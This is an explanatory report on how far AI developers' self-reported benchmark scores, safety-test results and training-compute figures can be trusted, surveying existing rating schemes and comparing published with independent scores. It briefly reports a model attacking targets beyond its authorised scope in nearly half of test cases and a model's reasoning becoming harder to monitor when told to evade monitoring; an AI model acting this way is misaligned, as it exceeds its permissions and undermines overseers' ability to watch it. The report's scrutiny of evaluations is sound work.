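# Credibility ratings for AI developers' self-reported safety and compute figures

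## What figures do AI developers report, and what does it mean to rate their credibility?

Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, publish most of the numbers that outsiders use to judge those models. These numbers are of three kinds: scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks; results of safety tests; and training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make the model. A figure is called self-reported, or first-party, if it comes from the model's own developer, and a third-party result if someone else produced it.

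A credibility rating is a published judgement of how far people can rely on one stated figure. It differs from verification, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confirming whether a specific claim is true, with a training compute figure as an example. Verification needs evidence that the developer does not control, and outsiders seldom have it. A rating is for readers who have to use the figure without that evidence.

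### The three kinds of figure

Developers publish benchmark scores in launch posts, technical reports and model cards (the documentation page that accompanies a model). For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

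Developers report safety test results mainly in system cards, which describe a model's tests, safeguards and known risks at release. Some results also appear in the launch post. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, while others measure how the model behaves. For example, one OpenAI test gives the model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards.

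Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single multiplications). Developers who publish a total usually put it in a technical report. *Thomson* (2026), the report on a model family released in August, gives about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for Thomson-1.0-Large, from roughly 88,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). Other developers publish only the figures needed to estimate a total. NVIDIA (2026) lists 55 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used to process any one piece of text) and about 20 trillion training tokens (word fragments) in its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but no total. Using the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, an outsider can estimate the compute for the main training stage as 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

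Outsiders can repeat some of these measurements but not others. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark on it. Training, however, has already happened on the developer's machines, and no test of the finished model directly measures how much compute the training used. Safety tests fall between these two cases. OpenAI ran its main hacking tests on Astra without production safeguards. The version that customers receive refuses advanced hacking tasks, so a customer who repeated the tests would be measuring something else.

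### Who uses the figures, and who produces them

Regulators use training compute because it is a single number that is available before anybody has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains. Developers report compute with this threshold in mind. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model, gives a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP in a section on the model's legal classification. That is about 175 times below the threshold, so an error of a factor of two would not affect which side the model falls on. The 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Nemotron 3 Ultra is two-thirds of the threshold, excluding later training stages, so the model would reach the threshold if the true figure were about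 50% higher.

Companies and government agencies that buy AI systems use safety and capability figures to choose between them, and investors use the figures to value developers. Insurers need them to price policies. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, partly because the risks are poorly characterised. Forecasters and researchers plot the figures on charts and extrapolate from them. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small model, includes such a chart, with other models' compute taken from public reports and model cards. Its appendix warns that the training stages counted differ from model to model, but that warning is lost if someone copies a point from the chart without it.

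The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared self-assessment with third-party evaluation in a report on AI accountability. According to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), self-assessment benefits from access to relevant material, and companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem two years later, noting that evaluators who don't share the companies' conflict of interest often lack their access.

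In practice readers rarely get both. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,955 public results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party reported results, and that party was often an outside leaderboard. Developer-only reporting was most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%), in which a model acts over many steps, and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure covers only benchmarks in public circulation, so it is less reassuring than it looks. When a developer builds a test for its own use, like the one behind Astra's 0%, others can report results on it only if the developer shares it. Developers' own documents seldom include outside results either. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), of which eight include any third-party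 evaluation.

### How a figure can mislead

A figure can mislead by chance, even if nobody is at fault. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). A score of 80% on 100 questions therefore has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the model's true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Chance is a bigger problem when measuring rare events. Zero bad outcomes in 100 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be a great many for a product with millions of users.

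Two figures with the same name may also count different things. Compute figures differ mainly in which training stages they include. *Limite 1B* leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, sets a stricter standard, under which the figure should cover all stages, be given to one significant figure, and come with a description of the method. No rule requires every developer to count that way. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two open sets of guidelines, one from an industry body and one a draft from the European Commission. A single document can also contain two figures that are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's card gives 20 trillion tokens for the training run and 14.8 trillion for the training datasets, presumably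 because the model saw some text more than once. An outsider who used the smaller number would underestimate the compute by about a quarter.

Benchmark scores depend heavily on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which a tester runs the model. ARC Prize, which maintains ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. The model reached 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI published the 99.9%, with a footnote that its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". Both scores are correct, but comparing the higher one with a rival's score from the Standard harness would lead to a wrong conclusion. Comparisons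 of this sort are common. Of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed*, 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while eight reran the competing models under one setup.

Developers can also run a test several ways and publish the best result. OpenAI states in its notes that its scores are the maximum at any effort, meaning any setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the results at all six settings, so the effect of choosing the best one can be separated from the effect of the harness. On the Provider Adapter harness, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so choosing the best setting added at most 3.2 points. On the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by between 36 and just over 80 points, depending on the setting. The harness made almost all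 of the difference in this case, but reporting only the maximum on the Standard harness would have hidden a 45.2-point spread.

Omission means leaving out either a whole test that the developer ran or a condition of a test that it reported. Unreported tests are hard to count. For missing conditions, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 pairings of model and benchmark that both a developer and a third party had reported on, the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries contained 0.0%. These percentages describe only what reached the database, so a setting that a developer explained only in the prose of a long report may have been counted as missing.

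That leaves honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods, which can look identical from outside. Simple arithmetic can reveal some mistakes, but a developer who wanted to deceive would choose numbers that agree. *EngGPT2* reports that one training phase took about 2,000 GPU-hours and was completed in about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs. But 512 GPUs running for 20 hours would use 10,240 GPU-hours. The full set may have run only briefly, as "up to" allows, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The discrepancy is about 3% of the total and hardly matters.

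| How the figure misleads | Does a check of the number alone reveal it? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes, given the number of questions or runs | Repeated runs |
| Different definition | No | A statement of what the figure counts |
| Different harness | No | Published settings, or a rerun on a common harness |
| Selection of the best run | No | Results from every run and setting |
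| Omission | No, since there is no number to check | A test plan published in advance, or internal records |
| Honest mistake | Sometimes, if the number is impossible or clashes with another | Recalculation from raw logs, or a rerun |
| Deliberate falsehood | Only if the author was careless | Evidence outside the developer's control |

A third-party rerun helps with several rows of the table at once, but it reveals a gap without explaining it. OpenAI reported 99.9% where an outside tester got 62.7%, and it took a breakdown by harness and setting to rule out that OpenAI had invented its figure. Without a rerun, invention is the hardest problem to rule out. Of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits, only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception.

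### Which way the incentives point

Developers have an incentive to report high scores for ordinary capabilities, because those scores sell the product. For dangerous capabilities, the incentive is mostly to report low scores, because a high result obliges a careful developer to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. A developer can get a low result without falsifying anything, through weak elicitation (making little effort to bring out the model's best performance). The same practice should therefore be judged differently in the two settings. Taking the maximum score over all effort settings makes a model look better on a mathematics benchmark, but it is the prudent choice when testing whether the model can break into computers, because that test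 is meant to show what the model could do at its most capable.

Not every figure fits neatly into "up" or "down". In the opening paragraph of its launch post for Astra, OpenAI announced Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, alongside the mathematics results. OpenAI also treats Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" under its own risk policy and has limited what the released version will do. Skill at finding flaws is a hazard, but it is also a selling point to people who defend networks. A rater who assumed that developers always understate hacking scores would therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

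Developers might have reasons to report either low or high compute figures. A low figure can keep a model under a legal threshold or advertise thrift, and a high one can advertise scale. *EngGPT2*, for example, advertises thrift by putting the cost of its whole training run at about €500,000. The threshold motive is inferred from how the law works, not documented in practice, and it should not count against a developer whose total is far below the threshold, as EngGPT2's is.

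It is useful to know whether a figure serves its author's interest, because one that runs against that interest deserves more trust. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI seems to have little to gain by making that up.

### Credibility, disclosure and safety

A credibility rating for the 48% reported for GPT-5.6 Sol concerns only whether a competent outsider, running the same test on the same version of the model, would get something close to 48%. Safety and disclosure are separate questions. The result is bad for safety, since in nearly half the cases the model attacked something it had no permission to attack, but publishing it counts in OpenAI's favour. A safety grade would go down even if the figure were exact, and a disclosure grade would go up even if the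 true rate were 20%. An unflattering figure can still benefit OpenAI, because Sol is the older model and a worse result for it makes the 0% for its successor more impressive.

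## Which ratings exist today, and what do they measure?

Several organisations publish ratings that a reader could mistake for credibility ratings. Some label a single database entry or benchmark result, while others grade a whole company. Most of these ratings wouldn't go down if a developer published a false number. The main exception is the "verified" mark on some leaderboards, which a score receives only if someone other than the developer runs the test or controls its conditions.

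### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of machine-learning models with their training compute, parameter counts and dataset sizes. Developers often don't report these values, so Epoch's staff estimate them and label how uncertain each entry is. *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, defines three labels as 90% confidence intervals. If the labels are accurate, about nine in ten true values will lie within the label's stated factor of the recorded value.

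| Label | True value lies within | Range for a recorded value of 10²⁴ FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ | The developer reported the value, or enough details to calculate it |
| Likely | 10× | 10²³ to 10²⁵ | An important detail is missing or ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31× | 3.2 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch had to assume most of the details, such as hardware and training time |

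Epoch's staff choose a label by asking which parts of an estimate are uncertain and how much each could change the result. Suppose a developer reports its hardware and training time but not its utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed that the training run achieved. Utilisation for language models is typically between 0.3 and 0.5, so a wrong guess within that range changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7 at most, and the entry is still Confident. Epoch gives MedBERT, a medical language model, as an example of the next label down, Likely. Its developers said that they trained it for one week on one V100 graphics processor, but not which number format they used, and the format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch had only second-hand reports from which to estimate how long OpenAI trained the model and on what hardware.

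These ranges are wide, even for the highest rating. With a Confident label, the estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Nemotron 3 Ultra would have a range of 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁵, which includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An error of that size matters much less on charts that cover many orders of magnitude.

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have had this definition since June 2024. Its advantage is that it can be tested. When a developer publishes a figure that Epoch had estimated, readers can check whether it falls inside the range and, after enough cases, whether the 90% is accurate. Epoch's description of the method doesn't include a count of how many published figures have fallen inside the range.

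One limit of Epoch's labels as credibility ratings is that each entry gets a single label for compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on whichever of the three is most uncertain. For example, anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model exactly. But if its developer keeps the training data secret and Epoch has to guess the dataset size, the entry may still be labeled Speculative, and a reader who wanted only the parameter count would trust it far too little. The error is on the cautious side, but rating each figure would require three separate labels.

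The other, more serious limit is that the label measures how much Epoch had to guess, not whether the developer's figure is accurate. Epoch treats a directly reported value as Confident because there is "little room for error". A developer that overstated its compute tenfold would therefore get the best label, while one that published nothing would probably get a worse one. The label also doesn't show which training stages a reported total covers. Epoch's main compute column includes pretraining and any earlier model used as a component, and a separate column holds fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If a developer's total covers a different set of stages, it will get the top label even though it doesn't match the column's definition, unless somebody at Epoch notices.

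### Evaluation Cards

The nearest equivalent for benchmark scores is Evaluation Cards, a public tool that Reuel and colleagues described in June 2026. It combines results from leaderboards, papers and developers' reports, and attaches four signals to them. The team chose the signals after interviewing people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. All of the policy interviewees wanted to know who had reported a score, and nearly all of the technical ones wanted to know whether they could reproduce it.

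| Signal | Question | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record contain the basic settings for a rerun? | Temperature and maximum output length; for agentic benchmarks, also the harness, test plan and limits | A flag if anything is missing, with a list |
| Completeness | How much documentation does the benchmark have? | 28 fields, such as its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations | A score from 0 to 1 |
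| Provenance | Who reported the score, and did anyone else? | The reporter's stated relationship to the developer; risks linked to the benchmark | First-party, third-party or collaborative |
| Comparability | Do different reports of the same score agree? | Scores and settings from two or more reports | A flag if they differ by more than 5% of the scale |

#### Reproducibility and completeness

The standard for reproducibility is low. For an ordinary benchmark, a record needs only the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words) and the maximum output length, not the exact prompt, random seed or hardware. Even so, 48,698 of the 50,461 results (each one model's score on one benchmark by one metric) fail, which is the 96.5% given earlier. The maximum length is missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, the test plan and limits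 are always missing. Even the third parties' 16.6%, on the pairs that developers had also reported, is poor when most records need only two numbers.

The tool's simplified view for policy readers shows a failed check as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This can overstate what is missing, because a developer that published every prompt it used but left out the temperature would still get the warning.

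Completeness is the average over the 28 fields, each with equal weight. The median benchmark scores 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields. This low score mainly reflects the tool's own coverage rather than how well benchmark makers document their work. The tool takes most of the documentation from machine-generated summaries. It has one for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark is not among them. In the record for GPT-5, the benchmarks with a summary score 93% and the others 11%.

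#### Provenance

Reporters declare their own relationship to the developer, and a third party isn't necessarily neutral. In one worked example, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The company that ran the test, Writer, is recorded as a third party, but it also develops and sells its own language models, so it might have a reason to make Moonshot's model look worse.

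The label "first-party only" means just that the database had no outside result for a benchmark as of June 2026, though one may exist elsewhere. In GPT-5's record, 27 of the 213 results come from OpenAI, and OpenAI is the only source for a few benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath.

#### Comparability

The comparability check takes the highest and lowest reported scores and divides the difference by the length of the metric's scale:

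(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible score − minimum possible score) > 0.05

On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the tool therefore flags any gap of more than 5 points, whether between parties or between different setups reported by the same party. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions, so it is too strict for small benchmarks and too lenient for large ones. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two honestly reported runs will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a 3-point gap would be much too large to attribute to chance, but the tool wouldn't flag it.

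Reuel and colleagues give two figures, 7.2% and 51.9%, for how often different parties' scores diverge by more than the threshold. They present these as equivalent in their appendix, but the denominators are very different.

- The 7.2% is a share of the model-benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported. Such pairs make up only 1.8% of the 49,865 in the database, or roughly 900. About 65 of them had a divergence on at least one metric.
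- The 51.9% is 94 out of 181 metric groups. A metric group is a set of scores from two or more organisations for the same model on the same benchmark and metric.

The two percentages probably differ because most of the 900 pairs don't contain two scores on the same metric. These pairs can't diverge, but they still count in the denominator and lower the percentage. Most readers will want to know how often two scores disagree when they can be compared, and 51.9% is the better figure for that. However, it comes from only 181 groups, which weren't chosen to be representative.

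It is also too early to read the 51.9% as an error rate, because some of the divergent scores may not describe the same thing. Sources use different names for the same model or benchmark, so the tool has to match them. When the team checked 200 names of each type by hand, the tool had matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can lead the tool to compare two different tests and report a divergence that isn't real. The paper's own example of divergence may also compare different things. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and a gap of 41 points is about what one would expect if the two organisations had tested different sizes.

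Neither of those organisations developed the model, so the 51.9% includes disagreements between outsiders, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of developers' honesty. Measuring developers' errors requires comparing their scores with independent runs under known settings, as Epoch did on GPQA.

#### Why there are no grades

Evaluation Cards has no letter grades, pass marks or rankings by completeness. One reason Reuel and colleagues give is "safetywashing", in which a developer might present a high completeness score as evidence of rigorous testing, when the score covers only the documentation. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the tool, likewise says in its guide *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* that a company's score is "a claim, not an audited fact", and that the tool offers no "ranking or seal of approval". However, every model's page has a badge showing the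 share of its results that are fully documented, such as 36% for 14 results out of 39, so people can easily rank the models themselves.

The tool would flag an invented score only if someone other than the developer had reported the same measurement, which would be rare because 98.2% of pairs have only one reporting party. An invented score listed with a temperature and a maximum length would pass the reproducibility check and look better than an honest score listed without them.

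### Verified marks on leaderboards

Some leaderboards go further and mark individual scores as verified, but their requirements differ. ARC Prize runs the tests itself, using tasks it keeps off the public internet, so its verified scores don't depend on the developer's claims. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems for a model to fix, lets teams submit results from tests they ran themselves. A submission gets a check mark if the team gives the maintainers access to its system and they reproduce its results on a sample of the problems. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, marks a result as verified if it carries a digital token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's machines.

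All three marks make it hard to invent a score, which no other rating in this section does, but they are weaker against the other problems. The Hugging Face token shows where a test ran, but the submitter may still have run it several times and kept the best score. SWE-bench's maintainers rerun the submitting team's own system, which confirms what that system can do but gives little evidence of how the same model would do in another one. ARC Prize's marks don't remove the effect of the harness either, as its two results for GPT-6 Astra showed.

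The word "verified" can also confuse people. In SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench benchmark, it means that human reviewers checked the problems. A developer that reports a score of 80% on it may be the only one that has measured that score.

Verified marks cover only benchmarks whose maintainers are willing to do the verification. They don't exist for training compute or for the safety tests that developers build for their own use.

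### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed scorecard of AI companies' disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information that a company discloses in enough detail. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

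#### Who writes the reports

The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves against all 100 indicators. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team wrote the reports from public documents. The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, are not in the index.

The reports that companies wrote scored about twice as high as those the team wrote, partly because a company can use its report to publish things that outsiders could never have found. The companies that took part may also be more open in general. To separate the two explanations, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. On these, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5. The companies that wrote their own reports therefore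 do seem more open, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so a good part of a company's rank depends on whether it wrote its own report.

The team's own searches were also incomplete. An AI agent given the same task found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it overlooked information they had found on an average of eight. The final reports used both sets of findings, though the researchers rejected some of the agent's as irrelevant. For companies that didn't take part, a missing point can mean that nobody found the disclosure.

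#### How the team checks claims

Two researchers independently judged whether each company's disclosures met the criteria for each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. For example, the question for the compute indicator is "Is the amount of compute used in the model's final training run disclosed?", and a company that gives a suitable number gets the point. Wan and colleagues describe no step in which anyone compared a disclosed number with outside evidence, and in many cases there would have been little to compare it with. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, but Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find it very difficult to estimate such costs.

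A disclosure can earn a point and still mislead, as IBM's answer on risk testing shows. It lists scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, such as deception and violence. The model under assessment was Granite 3.3, but the scores in the passage the paper quotes are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct. IBM may have included scores for the newer model elsewhere in its report, but a reader who had only the quoted passage would attach the numbers to the wrong model.

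Companies then had a week to send a first response to their scores, and many later emailed or met with the team. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. Letting companies reply is a good way to find mistakes that lowered their scores, but it's much less likely to uncover mistakes that raised them, since no company has a reason to point those out. The process therefore probably pushes scores up a little.

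A few indicators come close to measuring credibility, because they cover whether an outsider could check a result. Twelve of the 13 companies published the results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four reported risk tests when they released their models, and only IBM's were repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. These points could be useful inputs to a credibility rating, but the total score doesn't show them separately, and a company can earn just as many points for publishing its terms of use and an organisation chart.

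The index also contains inconsistent scores. The paper gives Anthropic's score as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, and Meta's as both 28 and 31. The higher scores are probably correct, because only they fit the paper's average of 36 for the group of seven companies that includes Anthropic and Meta.

#### What companies stopped disclosing about compute

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Using Epoch's estimates, Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have needed the most compute come from the developers that say the least about it. Some companies had been more open the year before:

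| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP | No figure |
| AI21 Labs | 768 NVIDIA A100 processors and 2,048 Google TPUs | About 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from NVIDIA |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure named as compute provider | No provider named |
| Meta | 16,000 NVIDIA A100 processors | 7.38 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, without the number of processors |

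The loss of AI21's total is the clearest case. Outsiders have to estimate that number for the newer model, so its entry in a database like Epoch's may well get a wider range. Meta's case is less clear. The team counted it as a partial loss because Meta no longer said how many processors it had used. But compute can't be calculated from the number of processors without knowing how long they ran, so Meta's newer disclosure may be more useful for estimating compute.

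Google said it withholds its FLOP total because the figure, together with the parameter count and other details, could show competitors how it builds its models and might help attackers reverse-engineer them. The worry about competitors is plausible and has nothing to do with whether Google's other numbers are accurate, so a rater shouldn't treat a missing compute figure as a sign of dishonesty.

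These individual cases are better evidence of a decline than the fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, because both the indicators and the set of companies changed between those years. The team replaced or rewrote most of the indicators, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged, and made several of them stricter. Seven of the nine companies that appear in both years scored lower in 2025, but the stricter indicators could account for some of that.

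### Safety scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades what companies do about safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

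The letter grades make some small differences look large. They follow the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic therefore missed a B− by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Scores based on expert judgement are unlikely to be accurate to 0.02 points.

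None of the index's six areas covers the accuracy of the figures that companies publish. The closest are Information Sharing and Risk Assessment. Information Sharing, which grades how well companies publish information, has the highest grades of the six, from B+ down to D−. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute's web summary of the results, attributes OpenAI's first place in Risk Assessment to its wider range of tests and its work with a variety of external testers. External testing does make results more credible, since outsiders may catch errors. But if the 0% that OpenAI reported for Astra's attacks on unauthorised targets should have been 5%, its grade would be the same unless a reviewer happened to find the mistake, because OpenAI would still have run as many tests with as many partners.

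Grades can also change for reasons unrelated to any figure. According to Axios, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes another set of ratings, which cover companies' risk management. It rates how well a company identifies, measures, and reduces the dangers of its models, and how well it assigns responsibility for doing so. Good risk-management procedures probably make honest mistakes in test results less common, but a rating of those procedures doesn't confirm any particular result.

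A reader who judges a developer's figures by its safety grade could easily trust the wrong ones. DeepSeek failed the Future of Life Institute's index, but anyone can download its main models, so outsiders can check its public benchmark scores using the same weights DeepSeek used. Anthropic came first in the index but keeps its models' weights private. Outsiders can test those models only through Anthropic's own service, and they must trust the company about which version is running.

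## How often do developers' benchmark scores differ from independent runs?

The most systematic comparison so far covers eight models on one benchmark, and it found no significant difference between published and independent scores. The sample is too small to rule out modest inflation, and much larger gaps have appeared elsewhere. Most of those gaps arose because developers and independent testers measured different things, which readers could not have seen from the headline figure.

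### Epoch's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. It divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score to get a *z* value. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 would count as significant, because chance alone produces a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

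| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
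| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the gaps comes close to 1.96. Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and only the most common answer counts.

Only seven of the eight rows test developers' self-reported scores. Mistral published no GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. That row has the most negative gap in the table, so including it makes developers' own scores look lower, relative to independent runs, than they were.

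### How much inflation the table could hide

Each of the eight tests is weak, because every developer could have added 3 points to its true score and still passed. With a standard error of 2.0, Grok 4's score would have failed only if it were at least 3.9 points too high. For Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, the standard error was 3.2 and the threshold was 6.3 points.

Pooling the seven self-reported scores gives a sharper test. Epoch didn't do this calculation, but its table has the necessary numbers. The seven gaps add up to 8.0 points, so the mean excess is 1.1. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that mean is the square root of the summed squares of the seven standard errors, divided by seven:

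√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, which is consistent with no inflation or with average inflation of up to about 3 points. Six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch's, but seven coin flips would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight.

Two complications affect this estimate in opposite directions. First, Epoch and the developers used the same questions. Most of Epoch's standard error reflects which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and that error largely cancels out when both scores come from the same set. The table provides some evidence of this. If the standard errors described the real noise in the gaps, about a third of the eight gaps should be larger than one standard error, but none is. Second, the published scores have noise of their own, which Epoch's test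 leaves out. The amount depends on how many runs each developer averaged. If every developer reported a single run, the pooled standard error would be at most about 1.1 points, much as before. If every developer averaged 16 runs, as Epoch does for most models, it would be at most 0.4, and an excess of 1.1 points would be statistically clear, though still too small to matter to most readers.

A rerun on the same questions also can't detect contamination, where a model saw the test questions during training, because the model would do equally well in both runs. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 could infer hidden answers from MMLU, a popular knowledge test, 57% of the time, well above chance. A comparison of published scores also leaves out any scores that developers chose not to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges in the notes on its index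 of overall capability that developers may report only the benchmarks on which a model does well, and it adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce the effect.

### Three large gaps

Anthropic claimed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. That gap would easily have failed the test above, but the model isn't in the table because Epoch included only one model per developer and used the newer Opus 4.1 for Anthropic. Epoch believes different evaluation settings caused the gap, but it couldn't identify which ones, since evaluators often don't publish their prompt or temperature.

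An independent score can be less accurate than the developer's own. Epoch gives no points for answers in the wrong format. Partly for that reason, Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A developer that knows how its model usually formats answers can avoid this loss. There is no evidence that formatting explains the Claude result, but a gap alone doesn't show which score is wrong.

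OpenAI's o3 had a larger gap, and more is known about the cause. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 could solve just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose development OpenAI had funded. The next-best model at the time scored about 2%. Epoch, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got around 10% (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI's chief research officer had said in December that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computation per problem. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the 25% was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing than the one OpenAI released. Some of the gap may also come from Epoch's use of a newer edition of the problems.

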